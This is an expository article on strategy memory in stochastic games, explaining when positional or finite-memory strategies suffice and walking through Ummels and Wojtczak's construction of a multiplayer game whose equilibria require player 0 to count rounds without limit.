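# Why optimal strategies in stochastic multiplayer games can require infinite memory

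## What is a stochastic game, and what does a strategy remember?

A stochastic game is a mathematical model of a contest that runs in stages. At every stage the game is in some state, one or more players choose actions, and their choices and chance together determine the next state. Lloyd Shapley introduced the model in 1953. Economists, evolutionary biologists and computer scientists have since used it for situations in which a decision both earns something now and changes the position from which everyone decides next.

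Some of the best-known stochastic games have four states or fewer and two actions per player. In many stochastic games, a player can play well using a lookup table or a machine with a few internal states. In others, no machine with finitely many internal states plays optimally, however large it is, and in some, no such machine achieves anything at all. In *The Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Stochastic Multiplayer Games*, Ummels and Wojtczak (2011) construct a finite game where every equilibrium in which the first player wins with probability 1 requires infinite memory. The puzzle is what a player could need to remember, without limit, in a game with so few states and actions.

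### The game

The two main kinds of stochastic game are turn-based and concurrent. In a turn-based game, every state belongs either to one player or to chance, and play moves a token along the edges of a directed graph. The owner of the current state chooses the edge, and at a chance state the edge is drawn from a fixed probability distribution. In a concurrent game, several players choose at the same moment. *Strategy Complexity of Büchi and Transience Objectives in Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues, 2024) defines the two-player case. In state s, one player picks an action a, the other independently picks an action b, and the next state is drawn from a distribution p(s, a, b). Both players then learn a, b and the new state. A turn-based game is the special case in which at most one player's action matters at each state. Concurrent games are harder because a player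 may have to randomise to avoid being predictable, as in rock-paper-scissors.

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a stochastic game with one player, and a Markov chain is one with no players, only chance. A game without chance states is deterministic.

A play is the resulting infinite sequence of states (and, in concurrent games, actions). A history is a finite initial part of a play. In games without hidden information, every player sees the whole history, so the question is how much of it they need to remember.

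What a player wants is an objective, usually a set of plays that count as wins. A few kinds recur throughout the subject.

- Reachability: visit a target set of states at least once.
- Büchi: visit the target set infinitely often. The co-Büchi objective is to remain, from some point on, inside a given set for good.
- Parity: each state carries a number, its colour, and the smallest colour that occurs infinitely often must be even. (Some authors use the largest colour. Nothing of substance depends on this.)
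- Mean payoff: stage t yields a reward r_t, and the player cares about the long-run average, usually the limit inferior of (r_1 + … + r_n)/n as n grows.

Reachability, Büchi and parity objectives are all omega-regular, meaning that a finite automaton can recognise the winning plays. Parity is the general case, because any game with omega-regular objectives can be converted into a parity game on a larger graph. Büchi, parity and mean-payoff objectives are prefix-independent, meaning that changing any finite initial part of a play does not change the result. Reachability is not prefix-independent in general, but it is when the target states are terminal, so that a play that reaches one stays there.

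With a win-or-lose objective, a player's payoff is the probability of winning. (Assigning probabilities to sets of infinite plays takes some measure theory.)

### Strategies and their memory

A strategy is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability distribution over actions, to each history at which it is the player's turn to move. A pure strategy never randomises. Histories can be arbitrarily long, and the rule can treat any two of them differently, so a strategy defined this way is an infinite table with one row for each such history.

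A strategy can be split into a memory structure and a choice rule. The memory structure consists of a set M of memory states, an initial memory state m₀ and an update rule δ, which changes the memory from m to δ(m, v) when the play visits state v. The choice rule maps the current memory state and game state to an action or a distribution over actions. When M is finite, computer scientists call the combination a Mealy machine. Ummels and Wojtczak point out that every strategy can be written this way, since M can be the set of all histories and the update rule can append the latest state. We therefore measure how much memory a strategy needs by how small M can be.

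Randour (2025), in *Simplicity Lies in the Eye of the Beholder*, illustrates this with a one-player game without chance. The game has three states, C (centre), L (left) and R (right). From C the player can move to L or R, and from either side the only move is back to C. The goal is to visit both L and R infinitely often. A pure strategy that looks only at the current state must make the same choice every time it is at C, so it never visits one of the sides. One bit of memory is enough to win, because the player can record which side they visited last and go to the other one from C.

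One can fold this bit into the game. The product of game and memory has as its states the pairs (m, v), and it moves from (m, v) to (δ(m, v), w) whenever the game moves from v to w. With l as the initial memory state, the play in the product runs

(l, C) → (l, R) → (r, C) → (r, L) → (l, C) → …

and uses four of the six pairs. At C the player now makes two different choices, but in the product these are choices at two different states, (l, C) and (r, C). A strategy with memory in the original game has become a strategy without memory in a bigger one.

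This holds in general, and most arguments against finite memory rely on it. If the game and M are both finite, so is their product, and once all players fix finite-memory strategies, the play is a finite Markov chain. With probability 1, the chain eventually enters a set of states that it never leaves, and it keeps returning to each state in that set at a fixed average rate. A finite machine therefore cannot do something infinitely often but ever more rarely.

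In the left-right game, the player can flip a fair coin on each visit to C instead of remembering a bit. The probability of missing a given side on all of the next k visits is then 2^(−k). This tends to zero as k grows, so the play visits both sides infinitely often with probability 1. That is weaker than certainty, because the play that goes left every time remains possible, although its probability is zero.

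The memory a strategy needs can also depend on when the player randomises. Main and Randour (2022), in *Different strokes in randomised strategies*, studied machines that can randomise their initial memory state, their choice of action or their memory updates. With unlimited memory, randomising at every step is equivalent to drawing one pure strategy at the outset and following it. This is Kuhn's theorem, which holds for players who never forget what they have seen and done. This equivalence fails with finite memory. The player who tosses a coin at every visit to C needs no memory, but to get the same behaviour from a single draw at the start, the player would have to draw from infinitely many pure strategies. Infinitely many of those produce sequences with no repeating pattern, which no finite machine can generate.

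The classes of strategy form a ladder, more or less.

| Strategy | What the choice depends on | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | Current state, without randomness | None |
| Memoryless | Current state, possibly with randomness | None |
| Finite-memory | Current state and memory state | A fixed finite number of memory states |
| Clock-based (Markov) | Current state and stage number | A counter that ticks once per stage |
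| Clock plus finite memory | Current state, stage number and memory state | Both of the above |
| Arbitrary | The whole history | Unlimited |

A clock is an unbounded memory that counts stages but records nothing about what the players did. A finite machine can record some of what they did but eventually loses count of the stages, so neither class of strategies contains the other. Terminology also varies in the literature. Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues (2022), in *Strategy Complexity of Reachability in Countable Stochastic 2-Player Games*, use "positional" for strategies that may randomise, and they avoid "stationary" because some authors apply it only to strategies that work from every starting state.

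Memory can also be public or private. If a strategy updates its memory deterministically, an opponent who knows the strategy and watches the play can work out the current memory state, so the memory is public even if no one reveals it. A clock is public for the same reason. Only random updates can keep the memory state hidden. Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Neyman (2025) observe in *Stochastic Games with Limited Public Memory* that public memory is an unusual restriction, because it gives the opponent more to react to without taking anything away from the player who has it. In the Big Match, a concurrent game, finite public memory is worthless, but finite private memory together with a clock is enough for near-optimal play. Dantam and Mayr (2026), in *Mean-Payoff-Parity and Lifting Strategies from MDPs to 2-Player Stochastic Games*, treat private memory as the default, since a player's internal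 memory state is not part of the history that everyone sees.

A strategy uses infinite memory when no single finite bound covers the memory it needs over the whole play. At any given stage, even a player who records everything stores only a finite amount, because a finite game has only finitely many possible histories up to that stage. The memory can grow very slowly. A player who counts stages needs only 20 bits to store the count at stage one million. Hansen and colleagues proved that in every finite two-player zero-sum game with long-run average payoffs, a player can come within any fixed error of the best guarantee using a number of memory states that, with probability close to 1, grows only logarithmically with the number of stages.

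A strategy that uses infinite memory can still be easy to describe. Randour gives the example of a player who must go round a loop N times before each visit to another state. A Mealy machine needs N + 1 memory states for this, whereas a programmer would use one counter. Many infinite-memory strategies similarly have a short description in words, or as a program whose counter has no upper limit, but they cannot be described as a finite-state machine.

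### Value and equilibrium

To judge a strategy in a two-player game with opposed interests (a zero-sum game), one looks at its worst case: the payoff it yields against the most damaging reply. The value of the game is the supremum of these guarantees over all the player's strategies,

val = sup_σ inf_π P_{σ,π}(win),

where σ ranges over the player's strategies and π over the opponent's. For expected rewards, an expectation takes the place of the probability. A theorem of Donald Martin from 1998 implies that, when both players have finitely many actions at each state, taking the supremum and infimum in the other order gives the same number for all the objectives above. The value is therefore also the lowest payoff to which the opponent can hold the player, up to any small error.

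An optimal strategy guarantees the value exactly. For ε > 0, an ε-optimal strategy guarantees at least val − ε. ε-optimal strategies always exist, by the definition of a supremum, but an optimal strategy may not, because the guarantees can approach the supremum without reaching it.

When a game has more than two players, or the players' interests are not directly opposed, the usual notion is the Nash equilibrium, which consists of one strategy for each player, chosen so that nobody gains by changing their own strategy alone. In an ε-Nash equilibrium, nobody gains more than ε this way. A player's value can still be defined by treating all the other players as a single hostile coalition. Ummels and Wojtczak note that in a two-player zero-sum game, a Nash equilibrium is exactly a pair of optimal strategies, so if a player has no optimal strategy, the game has no Nash equilibrium, only ε-equilibria.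 In other games, an equilibrium gives each player at least their value, and possibly more. One game can have many equilibria with different payoffs.

In an equilibrium, memory has a different use, which is to deter players from deviating. In a deterministic example from Ummels and Wojtczak, players 1 and 2 can each let the play continue to an end state where only player 0 wins, or divert it to a state where player 0 chooses between two exits. One exit rewards player 1 and the other rewards player 2. If player 0's choice depends only on the current state, at least one of the others has a positive chance of a reward from diverting, and so diverts. If player 0 remembers who diverted the play and takes the exit that rewards the other one, neither has a reason to divert it. Player 0 needs this one bit of memory even though it is never used in equilibrium play.

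### Three claims that are easy to confuse

"Optimal play needs infinite memory" can stand for several statements, and the differences matter for everything that follows.

A game may have no optimal strategy, for reasons that need not involve memory. One example is the Hide-or-Run game, also called the snowball game, in which a player hiding behind a bush wants to get home and an opponent has one snowball. In each round, the player hides or runs while the opponent simultaneously throws or waits. The player loses by running when the opponent throws. The player gets home by running when the opponent waits, or by hiding when the opponent throws, since the snowball is then gone. If the player hides and the opponent waits, the round repeats. If the player runs with probability ε in every round, an opponent who never throws lets the player get home eventually, and an opponent who throws at some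 point hits with probability at most ε. The value is therefore 1, and memoryless strategies can get arbitrarily close to it. But no strategy guarantees it, even with unlimited memory, because a player who never runs may stay behind the bush forever, and if the player runs with positive probability in some round, the opponent can throw in exactly that round.

A second claim is that an optimal strategy exists but every optimal strategy needs infinite memory. This can happen with one player and no chance. Suppose a player receives a reward of 0 for resting and −1 for each visit to a certain state, and wins by visiting that state infinitely often while keeping the long-run average reward at least 0. Dantam and Mayr describe the pattern that works, which is to visit the state at times 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. After about a million stages the player has made 21 visits, for an average of roughly −0.00002,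 and the average tends to 0. A strategy with finite memory that keeps visiting the state does so at some fixed positive rate, so its average stays below 0.

How bad that is depends on the scoring. If the payoff is the average, with the visits as a side condition, a machine that makes a visit once every thousand stages loses only a thousandth, so finite memory is enough for ε-optimal play. If the payoff is 1 for meeting the threshold and 0 for missing it, the same machine gets 0. The gap between optimal and ε-optimal play also appears in games where this choice of scoring doesn't arise. Kiefer and colleagues report that in turn-based reachability games with infinitely many states but finitely many moves at each, the player who wants to reach the target always has positional ε-optimal strategies for a given starting state, whereas optimal strategies, where they exist, can require a clock and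 one extra bit of memory.

The strongest claim is that even ε-optimal play needs infinite memory. Kiefer and colleagues analyse a version of the snowball game, called Simplified Bad Match, that restarts with a fresh snowball each time the player reaches home. The player must get home infinitely often. The old strategy now fails because the player takes the same risk on every trip. A player who runs with probability 1% per round, against an opponent who always throws at once, survives a hundred trips with probability about 37% and a thousand with probability about 0.004%. The player can instead halve the risk after every success, starting with 0.5% on the first trip and 0.25% on the second. The total risk is then at most 1%, and a lower starting risk makes it as small as we like, so the value is still 1. But the player has to know how many trips have already succeeded, and that number has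 no upper bound.

No finite machine can avoid this problem. Suppose the opponent tosses a coin each round to decide whether to throw. The game and the machine then form a finite Markov chain. With probability 1, either a snowball eventually hits the player or the machine enters memory states from which it will never run again, because a hit remains possible as long as running does. For any small δ, there is a number K such that one of these has happened within K rounds with probability at least 1 − δ. After K rounds, the opponent stops throwing permanently. A machine that no longer runs then hides forever, so the player gets home infinitely often with probability at most δ. Since δ can be arbitrarily small, every finite-memory strategy guarantees exactly 0 in a game whose value is 1. Keeping the memory private does not help, because the opponent only needs to know K, which depends on the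 machine's design and not on its current state.

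## When is little or no memory enough?

The basic reason many stochastic games need no memory is that what a player still wants and the best they can still get depend only on the current state. A choice that is good on the first visit to a state is then just as good on every later visit, so remembering the history gains nothing. This argument is incomplete, because a player can make a good choice at every stage and still end up with a bad plan, for instance by putting something off forever.

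### Discounted games

In the games that Shapley studied in 1953, delay has a cost. Every stage carries some chance that play ends, which amounts to discounting later rewards. Two players have opposed interests, and the first maximises the expected value of

r_0 + βr_1 + β²r_2 + …,

where r_t is the reward at stage t and β is a number between 0 and 1.

Suppose we already knew the value v(s′) of every state s′. The decision at a state s would then be an ordinary one-shot game, in which actions a and b yield

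r(s, a, b) + β Σ p(s′ | s, a, b) v(s′),

the reward now plus the discounted value of wherever play goes next. The value of this one-shot game has to equal v(s). That gives one equation per state, and the equations have exactly one solution, because an error of c in the guessed values causes an error of at most βc in the one-shot games. The player solves the one-shot game for each state and uses the resulting mixture of actions on every visit. Whatever the opponent does, the expected rewards from the first k stages, plus β^k times the expected value of the state reached, come to at least v(s). Since β^k tends to 0, the rewards alone guarantee v(s), and the player has an optimal memoryless strategy.

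The Hide-or-Run game shows how much the optimal strategy depends on discounting. Suppose getting home is worth 1, and each round spent behind the bush multiplies that by 0.99. The value of the game is then 10/11, and the optimal strategy is to run with probability 1/11 in every round. If the factor is 0.9999, the value is 100/101 and the player runs with probability 1/101. As the factor approaches 1, the probability of running tends to 0. Without discounting, the same calculation gives a running probability of 0, so the value stays at 1 in every round while the player remains behind the bush forever.

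In separate 1964 papers, Fink and Takahashi extended the memoryless result to games with several players whose interests need not be opposed. Alluwaym, Main and Schewe (2026) point out in *Simple Nash Equilibria for Qualitative Multiplayer Games* that Fink's proof relies on a fixed-point theorem, so it shows that a memoryless equilibrium exists but not how to construct one.

### Reachability, parity and finite automata

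Similar results hold for turn-based games without discounting, but a player trying to reach a target must do more than preserve the value. Suppose the player can either stay in the current state or step to the target. Both moves preserve a winning probability of 1, but a player who always stays never reaches the target and loses. The player must therefore choose a value-preserving move that also makes progress. In a finite turn-based game, one fixed move per state is always enough to do this. The opponent benefits from delay, so they only have to avoid moves that raise the value. Both players therefore have optimal positional strategies.

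In finite parity games, too, each player has a single positional strategy that is optimal from every starting state. Ummels and Wojtczak credit this result to Emerson and Jutla and to Mostowski, who proved it for deterministic games, and to several later groups, who extended it to games with chance.

Other omega-regular objectives may need memory, but only a finite amount. Taking the product of such a game with a finite automaton turns it into a parity game. An optimal positional strategy in the parity game then gives a strategy in the original game that needs only the automaton's states as memory.

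Even a finite memory can be very large. A Muller objective lists sets of colours, and a player wins if the set of colours seen infinitely often is on the list. Gurevich and Harrington gave each player a memory that keeps the colours in order of their latest appearance. With n colours this takes up to n! memory states, or 3,628,800 for ten colours. Cristau, David and Horn (2010), in *How do we remember the past in randomised strategies?*, recount how later work found the exact number of states needed for each Muller objective, and that number can differ between the two players. In the left-right game, for example, the player needs one bit of memory, but an opponent trying to stop them would need none. The opponent's goal is that at least one side eventually stops appearing, which is a Rabin objective, and positional strategies are always enough for Rabin objectives.

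### Several players

Ummels and Wojtczak prove that every finite turn-based multiplayer game with omega-regular objectives has an equilibrium in which all players use pure, finite-memory strategies.

The proof first converts all objectives to parity objectives. Each player then adopts the positional strategy that is optimal against a hostile coalition of all the others. If everyone does this, each player's chance of winning is at least their value at every state the play reaches. As soon as someone departs from this plan, the others punish them by jointly switching to a positional strategy that holds them to their value. A parity objective doesn't depend on what happened before the deviation, so the deviating player's chance of winning from then on is at most their value at the state where they left the plan. The plan already gave them at least that chance, so they gain nothing by deviating.

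Because the plan is pure, the players can see any departure from it at once. If they randomised, a departure could be mistaken for a chance outcome. To carry out the threats, the players only have to remember the previous state and, after a departure, who departed.

The strategies have to remain optimal after every history that they allow, not just be optimal from the start, a detail that an earlier proof by Chatterjee and colleagues got wrong. In Ummels and Wojtczak's counterexample, player 0 either leaves the game, which is worse for both players, or hands the move to player 1, who chooses between an ending where both win and one where only player 0 wins. Player 1's value at the start is 0, since a hostile player 0 would leave. A strategy in which player 1 chooses the losing ending is therefore optimal from the start, but no equilibrium includes it, because player 1 would choose to win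 instead on getting the move.

The theorem guarantees that some equilibrium exists, but it may not be the one we want. Suppose we fix in advance which players are to win with probability 1 and which are to lose with probability 1. Ummels and Wojtczak show that if any equilibrium has this result, however much memory it uses, then some pure finite-memory equilibrium has it too. Designated winners have nothing to gain from deviating, and neither does a designated loser as long as the play avoids every state where that player has a positive value. Within the remaining states, the players can act as a single player whose goal is that exactly the designated winners win. This is an MDP with an omega-regular objective, so finite memory is enough, and threats of the kind described above deter deviations.

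So in the game where player 0 can win with probability 1 only in infinite-memory equilibria, each of those equilibria must give some other player a winning probability strictly between 0 and 1.

### Equilibria without threats

Players need memory to make threats, and carrying out a threat can hurt the player who made it. A subgame-perfect equilibrium rules out empty threats, which a player would be better off not carrying out, by requiring the strategies to form an equilibrium after every history, including histories those strategies would never produce. Alluwaym and colleagues asked when deterministic turn-based games have subgame-perfect equilibria in which no player uses memory.

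They prove that one exists whenever each player aims to reach a target, stay forever inside a safe set, or satisfy a simple type of Muller objective in which, for every winning set, either all its subsets or all its supersets also win. This type includes Büchi and co-Büchi objectives, as well as parity objectives with colours 0, 1 and 2 when the smallest colour decides.

The proof is an algorithm that runs in polynomial time. It starts with a part of the graph that play cannot leave and where every state can be reached from every other. If all players move at random there, the play visits every state in that part infinitely often with probability 1. Players with a target inside it therefore win, and the others could not have won there with any strategy. Random moves can take play out of a set where a player wants to stay, so if such a player could keep the play safe alone, the algorithm fixes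 that player's moves first and looks at the smaller part that results. It then works backwards through the graph. If the player who controls a state can move to a solved state from which they win, they do so. Otherwise, the algorithm deletes moves to solved states as long as another move remains. These deletions can create new parts that play cannot leave, and the procedure repeats until every state has a rule.

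The randomness is sometimes unavoidable. In one example, six players stand in a circle and pass a token to a neighbour. Every second player wants the token to get beyond their two neighbours, and the other three want it never to get beyond theirs. If all six use fixed moves, someone can always gain from at least one starting position by passing the token the other way. If everyone passes at random, the token reaches everyone, so the three who want it to travel further win, and none of the other three can prevent this alone.

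For the next class of Muller objectives, players can need memory even when they randomise. In a second example, two players alternate, and each chooses between two routes. If each settles on one route for good, player 1 wins when the routes match and player 2 wins when they differ. A player who keeps using both routes forever loses. Without memory, a player either always takes the same route or mixes the two with fixed probabilities. If neither player mixes, the loser can win by switching routes. If only one mixes, that player can win by settling on the route that beats the other's. If both mix, either can win by settling on a single route. The game therefore has no memoryless equilibrium, although Ummels and Wojtczak's theorem guarantees one with finite memory.

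The result also fails if chance states are added. Alluwaym and colleagues cite turn-based games with chance that have no memoryless Nash equilibrium, even though every player only wants to reach certain terminal states. They leave open whether deterministic games always have positional equilibria when all players have reachability objectives, or when all have safety objectives.

### Randomness in place of memory

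Randomisation can replace memory in other games too, as a coin flip replaced a bit of memory in the left-right game. In two-player Muller games where every superset of a winning set is also winning, randomised strategies need no memory, although pure ones may need it. The amount of memory that randomisation saves depends on where the player is allowed to randomise.

Main and Randour give an example with two actions, a and b, and two memory states. A fair coin picks the memory state at the start, and the state never changes. In one state the player always plays b. In the other the player tosses a fair coin between a and b at every stage. If the first k actions are all b, the probability that a comes next is 1/(2(2^k + 1)), which is 1/4 at the first stage and 1/2050 after ten b's. This probability never reaches zero, yet with probability 1/2 the player never plays a. A finite machine that starts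 in a fixed memory state, updates deterministically and randomises only its actions cannot behave this way. If it plays a with positive probability at every stage, that probability has a smallest value, because there are finitely many memory states, so the machine eventually plays a with probability 1. Reproducing the two-state machine's behaviour with a fixed starting state and deterministic updates would therefore require infinite memory.

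Cristau and colleagues found the same effect in the snowball game. The thrower cannot stop the runner with high probability, but can try to keep the runner from escaping with certainty. A thrower who randomises only over actions must throw with a probability that tends to 0 without ever staying at 0, and that takes infinite memory. But the thrower can also toss a coin once, and then either keep the snowball forever or throw with probability 1/2 in each round. A runner who never runs may then wait forever, and one who runs in any round may get hit. This strategy needs only two memory states. Cristau and colleagues prove that, if memory updates can be random too, two memory states are enough for a player with a safety objective in any finite concurrent game, starting from any game state where that player can secure a positive chance of winning.

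Main and Randour compared all the combinations of randomising a machine's initial memory state, its actions and its memory updates. Randomising both the initial state and the actions gives a player more than randomising either alone. Random updates alone are neither stronger nor weaker than any of these, because a machine with only random updates cannot randomise its first action, while a machine with deterministic updates can never increase the number of memory states it might be in. Combining random updates with either of the other two is as powerful as randomising all three. Anyone who claims that finite memory fails in some game therefore needs to specify which kind of machine they mean.

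### From one player to two

A player's memory needs are usually easier to work out when there is no opponent, as in an MDP. Lifting theorems extend memory bounds from MDPs to two-player turn-based games, and Dantam and Mayr set out the main theorems.

Gimbert and Zielonka proved that if both players have optimal positional strategies in every Markov decision process with a given objective, they also have such strategies in every two-player game with that objective. Bouyer and colleagues extended this to pure finite-memory strategies, roughly if the same memory structure works on every graph.

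Gimbert and Kelmendi proved that if a player has optimal finite-memory strategies in every MDP, the player also has them against an opponent, provided the objective is prefix-independent and "inverse-submixing". The second condition means that if we cut two plays into finite pieces and splice them alternately, the result is at least as good for the player as the worse of the two. The theorem assumes nothing about the opponent's MDPs. The player remembers the opponent's latest choice at each of the opponent's states, and plays as if the opponent would repeat those choices forever. When the opponent changes a choice, the player switches to the strategy for the new set of choices, and resumes the old strategy where it left off if the opponent returns to the earlier choices. This lets the opponent splice together pieces of different plays, but the inverse-submixing condition prevents that from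 hurting the player.

This can take a lot of memory. If the opponent has k states with at most d moves each, and the player needs p bits in each MDP, the total is about k log₂ d + d^k · p bits. For ten states with two moves each, that is 10 bits for the record and 1,024p bits for the strategies. Even if p = 0, the record can have 1,024 different values.

Gimbert and Kelmendi suggested that the record was unnecessary when p = 0, because Gimbert and Zielonka's theorem would apply. Dantam and Mayr show that this holds only if the memoryless strategies are pure. In their counterexample, the opponent makes k two-way choices, then the player makes k, and the round repeats. Each choice adds 1 to one running total and subtracts 1 from another, or the reverse. If the player copies the opponent's choices, these changes cancel out and every total grows by a bonus of 2^(−2k) per round. The player wins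 if the long-run average change in each of the 2k totals is positive. A memoryless randomised strategy is optimal in every MDP with this kind of objective, but copying the opponent in the game takes 2^k memory states, one for each pattern the opponent might play.

Fewer are not enough, even if the player randomises and keeps the memory private. Suppose the player has m memory states, with m less than 2^k, and the opponent repeats one pattern forever. In any one memory state, the player's probabilities of producing the various patterns add up to 1. Summed over all the patterns the opponent could repeat, the player's long-run success rates therefore come to at most m. For at least one pattern, the player makes a mistake in at least a fraction 2^(−k) of the rounds. The bonus is too small to make up for mistakes at that rate, so one of the averages is negative and the player loses with probability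 1. (Some objectives are much cheaper. For a positive average reward combined with a parity condition, randomised strategies need only as many memory states as there are even colours.)

If the objective is not inverse-submixing, the memory required can jump from none to infinite. Dantam and Mayr's example has two states. The opponent owns the first, where each stage gives the player a reward of −1, and the player owns the second, where each stage gives a reward of +1. The owner of the current state decides whether to stay or move to the other. The player wins if the play eventually stays in the opponent's state forever, or if it returns there infinitely often and the running total of rewards does not fall to minus infinity.

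With unlimited memory, the player always wins by tracking how far the total has fallen, staying in the second state until it has recovered, and then going back. If the player uses a finite-memory strategy, the opponent can reduce the player's chance of winning to 0. Let p be the smallest positive probability with which the strategy ever returns to the opponent's state. The opponent then leaves that state with probability p/2 at each stage. On average, visits to the opponent's state last 2/p stages and visits to the player's state last at most 1/p. The average reward is therefore −1/3 or lower, and the total falls to minus infinity. If the strategy ever reaches a memory state in which it never returns to the opponent's state, the player loses that way instead.

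In every MDP with this objective, by contrast, each player has an optimal memoryless randomised strategy. When the costly visits have random lengths, their average length is fixed, so the player can stay in the profitable state a little longer on average without counting. An opponent can instead choose the lengths after learning how the player's machine works.

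## How can a Nash equilibrium force players to count without limit?

Most of the infinite-memory games described so far go on forever, with a goal such as getting home infinitely often. Ummels and Wojtczak's game lasts two rounds on average, and each player only wants it to end in one of certain final states. In a two-player zero-sum game of this kind, both players have optimal positional strategies. In their game, however, player 0 can win only by counting the rounds without limit, because other players would leave if the count went wrong.

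### The players and the rounds

The published game has eleven players because it comes from a general method for simulating a computer with two counters. Five can be left out, because one never has a choice of moves and the other four monitor a second counter whose value never changes. The remaining six are player 0, player 2 and four monitors. A₀ and B₀ monitor even-numbered rounds, and A₁ and B₁ monitor odd-numbered rounds.

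Player 2 moves first and can take a safe exit, which makes player 2 win and everyone else lose. Otherwise round 0 begins, and player 2 then wins exactly when player 0 does. Each round has three steps.

1. The A-monitor on duty may quit. This ends the game. The A-monitor then wins with probability 1/3, and everyone else loses.
2. The B-monitor on duty may quit, on the same terms except that the probability of winning is 1/6.
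3. If both stay, chance decides what happens. With probability 1/2, the next round begins. With probability 1/4, the game ends, players 0 and 2 win, and all the monitors lose. (In the published game, this branch leads to the second counter.) With the remaining probability of 1/4, play enters the counter gadget, a small piece of the game graph where player 0 makes a choice.

In the counter gadget, player 0 either moves to a marked state or tosses a fair coin. On heads the game ends, and on tails player 0 faces the same choice again. From the marked state, the game ends without further choices. Players 0 and 2 win in all these cases, so player 0 is indifferent to how the game ends.

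The monitors have a stake in how the game ends, because each ending settles two bets, one between the monitors on duty in the current round and one between those on duty in the previous round.

| How the gadget ends | Current round's monitors | Previous round's monitors |
|---|---|---|
| Through the marked state | A wins with probability 3/4, B with probability 1/4 | A wins |
| Through the coin toss | A wins | B wins |

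Let c_n be the probability that play reaches the marked state once it has entered the gadget in round n. Player 0 controls this number. Moving straight to the marked state makes it 1, tossing the coin forever makes it 0, and tossing the coin exactly twice before moving makes it 1/4, since both tosses have to come up tails. Round 0 is an exception. There player 0 has no choice and play goes directly to the marked state, so c_0 = 1. (There is no previous round to bet on yet, so A₁ and B₁ each win with probability 1/2 if the game ends in that gadget.)

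### Why every monitor must be exactly indifferent

Suppose that in some equilibrium, player 2 lets the game begin and player 0 then wins with probability 1. No monitor can ever quit in this equilibrium. If everyone stays, round n begins with probability 2^(−n). This is never zero, so a monitor who quit in any round would give player 0 a positive probability of losing.

Let a_n and b_n be the probabilities that the A-monitor and the B-monitor on duty in round n go on to win, as they stand at the start of that round. If the game ends in a counter gadget, in this round or a later one, exactly one of these two monitors wins. If it ends in any other way, neither does. The probability that it ends in a counter gadget is

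1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1/2,

so a_n + b_n = 1/2.

The A-monitor can get 1/3 by quitting, so it quits if a_n, its probability of winning by staying, is lower. Likewise, the B-monitor quits if b_n is below 1/6. Since a_n and b_n add up to 1/2, a_n must be exactly 1/3 and b_n exactly 1/6. If player 0 raised a_n to 0.34, for example, b_n would fall to 0.16 and the B-monitor would quit.

### How indifference halves a number in every round

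The A-monitor on duty in round n can win in that round's gadget, in the next round's gadget, or in round n + 2 or later.

Play enters the gadget in round n with probability 1/4. The A-monitor loses there only if play goes through the marked state and the B-monitor's 1/4 chance then comes up. The A-monitor therefore wins in round n with probability 1/4 · (1 − c_n/4).

Play enters the next round's gadget with probability 1/2 · 1/4 = 1/8. By then the A-monitor belongs to the previous round's pair and wins exactly if play reaches the marked state. This contributes c_{n+1}/8. The probability that the A-monitor wins before round n + 2 is therefore

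p_n = 1/4 − c_n/16 + c_{n+1}/8.

Round n + 2 begins with probability 1/4, and the same monitor is then on duty again, so

a_n = p_n + a_{n+2}/4.

In equilibrium, a_n and a_{n+2} are both 1/3. This leaves p_n = 1/3 − 1/12 = 1/4. Putting that into the formula for p_n gives

1/4 − c_n/16 + c_{n+1}/8 = 1/4,

and therefore c_{n+1} = c_n/2. Since c_0 = 1, player 0 has to make c_n equal to 2^(−n) in every round.

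| Round n | c_n | A-monitor wins in round n | A-monitor wins in round n + 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3/16 | 1/16 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 7/32 | 1/32 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 15/64 | 1/64 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 31/128 | 1/128 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 63/256 | 1/256 |
| 10 | 1/1,024 | 4,095/16,384 | 1/16,384 |

The last two columns add to 1/4 in every row. As c_n shrinks, the A-monitor does better in the current round, so it has to get less from the next round to offset this gain.

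So far this shows only that player 0 must halve c_n each time. We also need to check that the monitors will stay if player 0 does so. In that case p_n is 1/4 in every round, and the equation for a_n becomes

a_{n+2} = 4a_n − 1.

One solution is a_n = 1/3 in every round. In any other solution, the distance from 1/3 quadruples every two rounds. Starting from 0.34, for example, the next values at two-round intervals are 0.36, 0.44, 0.76 and 2.04, which is too large to be a probability. The constant 1/3 is therefore the only solution that stays between 0 and 1. Every A-monitor gets 1/3 and every B-monitor 1/6 by staying, the same as they would get by quitting. Players 0 and 2 already win with probability 1. Nobody can gain by deviating, so this is an equilibrium.

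Player 0 can carry out this strategy without randomising, by tossing the game's coin up to n times in round n and then moving to the marked state. If player 0 randomises, counting the tosses is unnecessary. Moving to the marked state with probability 1/(2^(n+1) − 1) on every visit (1/3 in round 1, 1/7 in round 2, 1/15 in round 3) also makes c_n equal to 2^(−n). This probability depends on n, so player 0 still needs to know which round it is.

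Player 0 only has to remember the number of rounds, because every play that reaches round n has the same history, in which every monitor stayed and chance always chose to continue. The players don't need to threaten each other, because quitting ends the game and leaves nobody to punish. The other five players don't need any memory, since player 2 always lets the game begin and the monitors always stay.

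Ummels and Wojtczak (2009) published a first version of this game in *The Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Simple Stochastic Multiplayer Games*. There the counter was a whole number, the number of times that player 0 goes round a loop, and the monitors' indifference came down to a carry in binary addition. When the counter goes from 0 to 1, for example, the condition is

0.00111 + 0.00001 = 0.01

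in binary, or 7/32 + 1/32 = 1/4. Each further round adds one more 1 to the first number and one more 0 to the second. A number of loops makes sense as a counter only if player 0 doesn't randomise, so the proof covered only pure strategies. The later version uses the probability c_n instead, which is well defined however player 0 chooses to move.

Indifference can enforce other operations besides halving. The same calculation gives c_{n+1} = c_n if the previous round's A-monitor wins only half the time after the marked state, and c_{n+1} = 2c_n if it wins a quarter of the time. These operations, together with a way to check whether c_n is 1, are enough to simulate a computer.

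### Why a finite memory fails

If player 0 has m memory states and updates them deterministically, the value of c_n depends only on the memory state in which player 0 enters the gadget and on whether n is odd or even, because the game graph has one gadget for odd rounds and another for even ones. Over the odd rounds, c_n can therefore take at most m different values, but equilibrium requires infinitely many different values (1/2, 1/8, 1/32 and so on). With ten memory states, for example, player 0 must get c_n wrong by round 21.

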